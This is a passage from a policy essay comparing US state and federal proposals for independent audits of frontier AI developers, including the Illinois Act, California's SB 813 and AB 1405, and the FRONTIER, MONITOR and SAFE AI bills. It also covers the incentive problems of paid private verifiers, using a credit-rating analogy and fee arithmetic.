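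The Act also protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor. This gap is unfortunate because two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but the NYU Stern center reports that the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

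California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) directs a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the state's standards is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it.

An earlier draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Another draft, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, covered assessments against "advanced safety standards" as well as checks of legal compliance. Those assessments could have included a robustness test. The final definition of a covered audit includes only internal controls,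 processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. Removing the presumption gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit, but it also makes a certificate from a lenient auditor less valuable.

The companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered people from selling or conducting covered audits. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't seek or accept a job with the auditee while auditing it. An earlier version extended that ban to 12 months after the audit. Without that extension, an auditor can start negotiating for a job at the company immediately after finishing a favourable report, unless another conflict-of-interest rule prevents it.

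Virginia has so far only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a joint commission to consider whether a framework for independent verifiers is feasible, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also examine how the state could license verifiers. The Transparency Coalition thinks legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

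### The bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill's duties vary with the developer's size. The July version would have licensed private verifiers and given them a harder job than Illinois gives its auditors. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a verifier would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

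A company that follows a weak plan could pass in Illinois but should fail under that test. If the plan relies on a classifier that experts can defeat in an hour, the verifier would have good reason to call the plan inadequate. The result would still depend on what counts as acceptable and how hard the verifier tried to break the safeguards. OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for outside audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

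The July version of Trahan's bill could also have displaced the Illinois audits before they began. According to Trahan's office, as reported in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would have become a federal matter. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version wouldn't override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards.

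Transformer compares it with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals was law as of 4 December 2026.

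The MONITOR Act would give a regulator the most power to obtain evidence, because a developer would have to supply whatever the regulator needed before releasing its model. This would improve knowledge of robustness only if the regulator asked for strong attacks on the finished product, including its safeguards. A regulator that accepted the developer's own test reports would have the same problem as an Illinois auditor who sees only records.

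### Evaluators inside the companies

The promises by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to host embedded evaluators are voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists embedded evaluators as one of several competing designs, alongside licensed verifiers, a single testing body and government approval before release.

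An embedded evaluator who attends the safeguards team's meetings may learn of test runs missing from the logs, or see an engineer loosen a classifier's threshold after the official test.

A company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. A pledge would be much stronger if it guaranteed that evaluators may attack the live safeguards, publish their conclusions without the company's approval, and stay after a bad report. Under the SAFE AI draft, the evaluators would come from the government, so the company wouldn't employ them and presumably couldn't remove them. The draft would therefore come closer to the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who controls the auditor.

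### The case for licensed private verifiers

Supporters of private verifiers argue that technical rules for AI are hard to write into law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the private-verifier approach, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The government would set the outcome, such as adequate control of catastrophic risk, and license several verifiers to assess it. The verifiers would compete to develop better tests, and one whose judgements failed in practice could lose its licence.

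This suits robustness in one respect, because a verifier could change its attacks every month without waiting for a legislature or a standards body.

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a related scheme in 2023, in which a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client. Scholl notes that Fathom's proposal doesn't give verifiers this power. A verifier that finds a fault may therefore have to either overlook it or refuse certification and risk losing the client.

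### Scholl's argument from credit ratings

Scholl thinks competition would push verifiers towards low standards, as it did with the credit-rating agencies that banks chose and paid before the 2008 crash. The agencies had government certification, as Fathom's verifiers would. An agency that refused business lost market share immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

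Suppose a verifier earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years. Failing the developer would cost the verifier $5 million in fees. If its licence is worth $20 million, passing a weak safeguard makes financial sense unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds 25%. Catastrophes are rare, so a verifier that waits to see whether one happens may collect fees for many years without risking its licence.

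Illinois and California both let the developer pay its auditor and forbid fees that depend on the result. Illinois also bans either side from having a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, such as a bonus for a pass, but the $5 million in the example comes from the prospect of being hired again. The Illinois Act doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

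Supporters of audits reply that reputation restrains auditors. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. Scholl accepts that Andersen's clients left, but argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. FTX's accountants, for example, paid a fine of only $745,000. A regulator with three competent AI verifiers might likewise hesitate to close one.

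Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict verifiers. People who buy buildings want strong fire codes because their own property could burn, but a company that buys an AI system may prefer a lenient verifier and quicker access to new features, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

The comparison with credit ratings is weaker for safeguards than for some other AI risks. A bad loan can take years to default, but a skilled tester can sometimes show within hours that a safeguard fails. A regulator could therefore attack a random sample of certified products itself. In the example, leniency would no longer be profitable if the regulator re-tested three in ten, found every weak safeguard it tested and always withdrew the licence. The sample would have to be larger in practice, because real re-tests would miss some weaknesses and few regulators would withdraw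 a licence after one mistake. Re-testing would help less with dangers that nobody can safely reproduce.

### Professional rules and other ways to pay

Another reply is that professional rules can keep a paid auditor honest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the White House accord's commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai would have auditors disclose commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if customers or governments demanded these qualifications. Desai's criticism of the accord is still correct, and the proposals would make a narrow or conflicted audit easier to spot, though the auditor would still have an interest in keeping the client.

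Random assignment would do more, because it would stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. A regulator could keep some of that competition by assigning more audits to verifiers whose past conclusions had held up in re-tests. But only a few companies train the largest models, so with one audit each per year, the regulator might take a long time to learn which verifiers were best.

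Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the auditee to pay. Taxpayers could fund government testers, as they do at CAISI and UK AISI. That would remove the fee but leave testing exposed to political pressure and budget cuts. Donors can pay for work like METR's, but they can't make a company give auditors access.

A levy on developers is probably the most practical alternative. Illinois will charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of running its Act. The state could amend the law to collect audit fees in the same way, then appoint and pay the auditors itself. Five companies that each needed a $1 million annual audit would together contribute $5 million a year. The companies would still pay for the audits, but none could reward or punish its own auditor.
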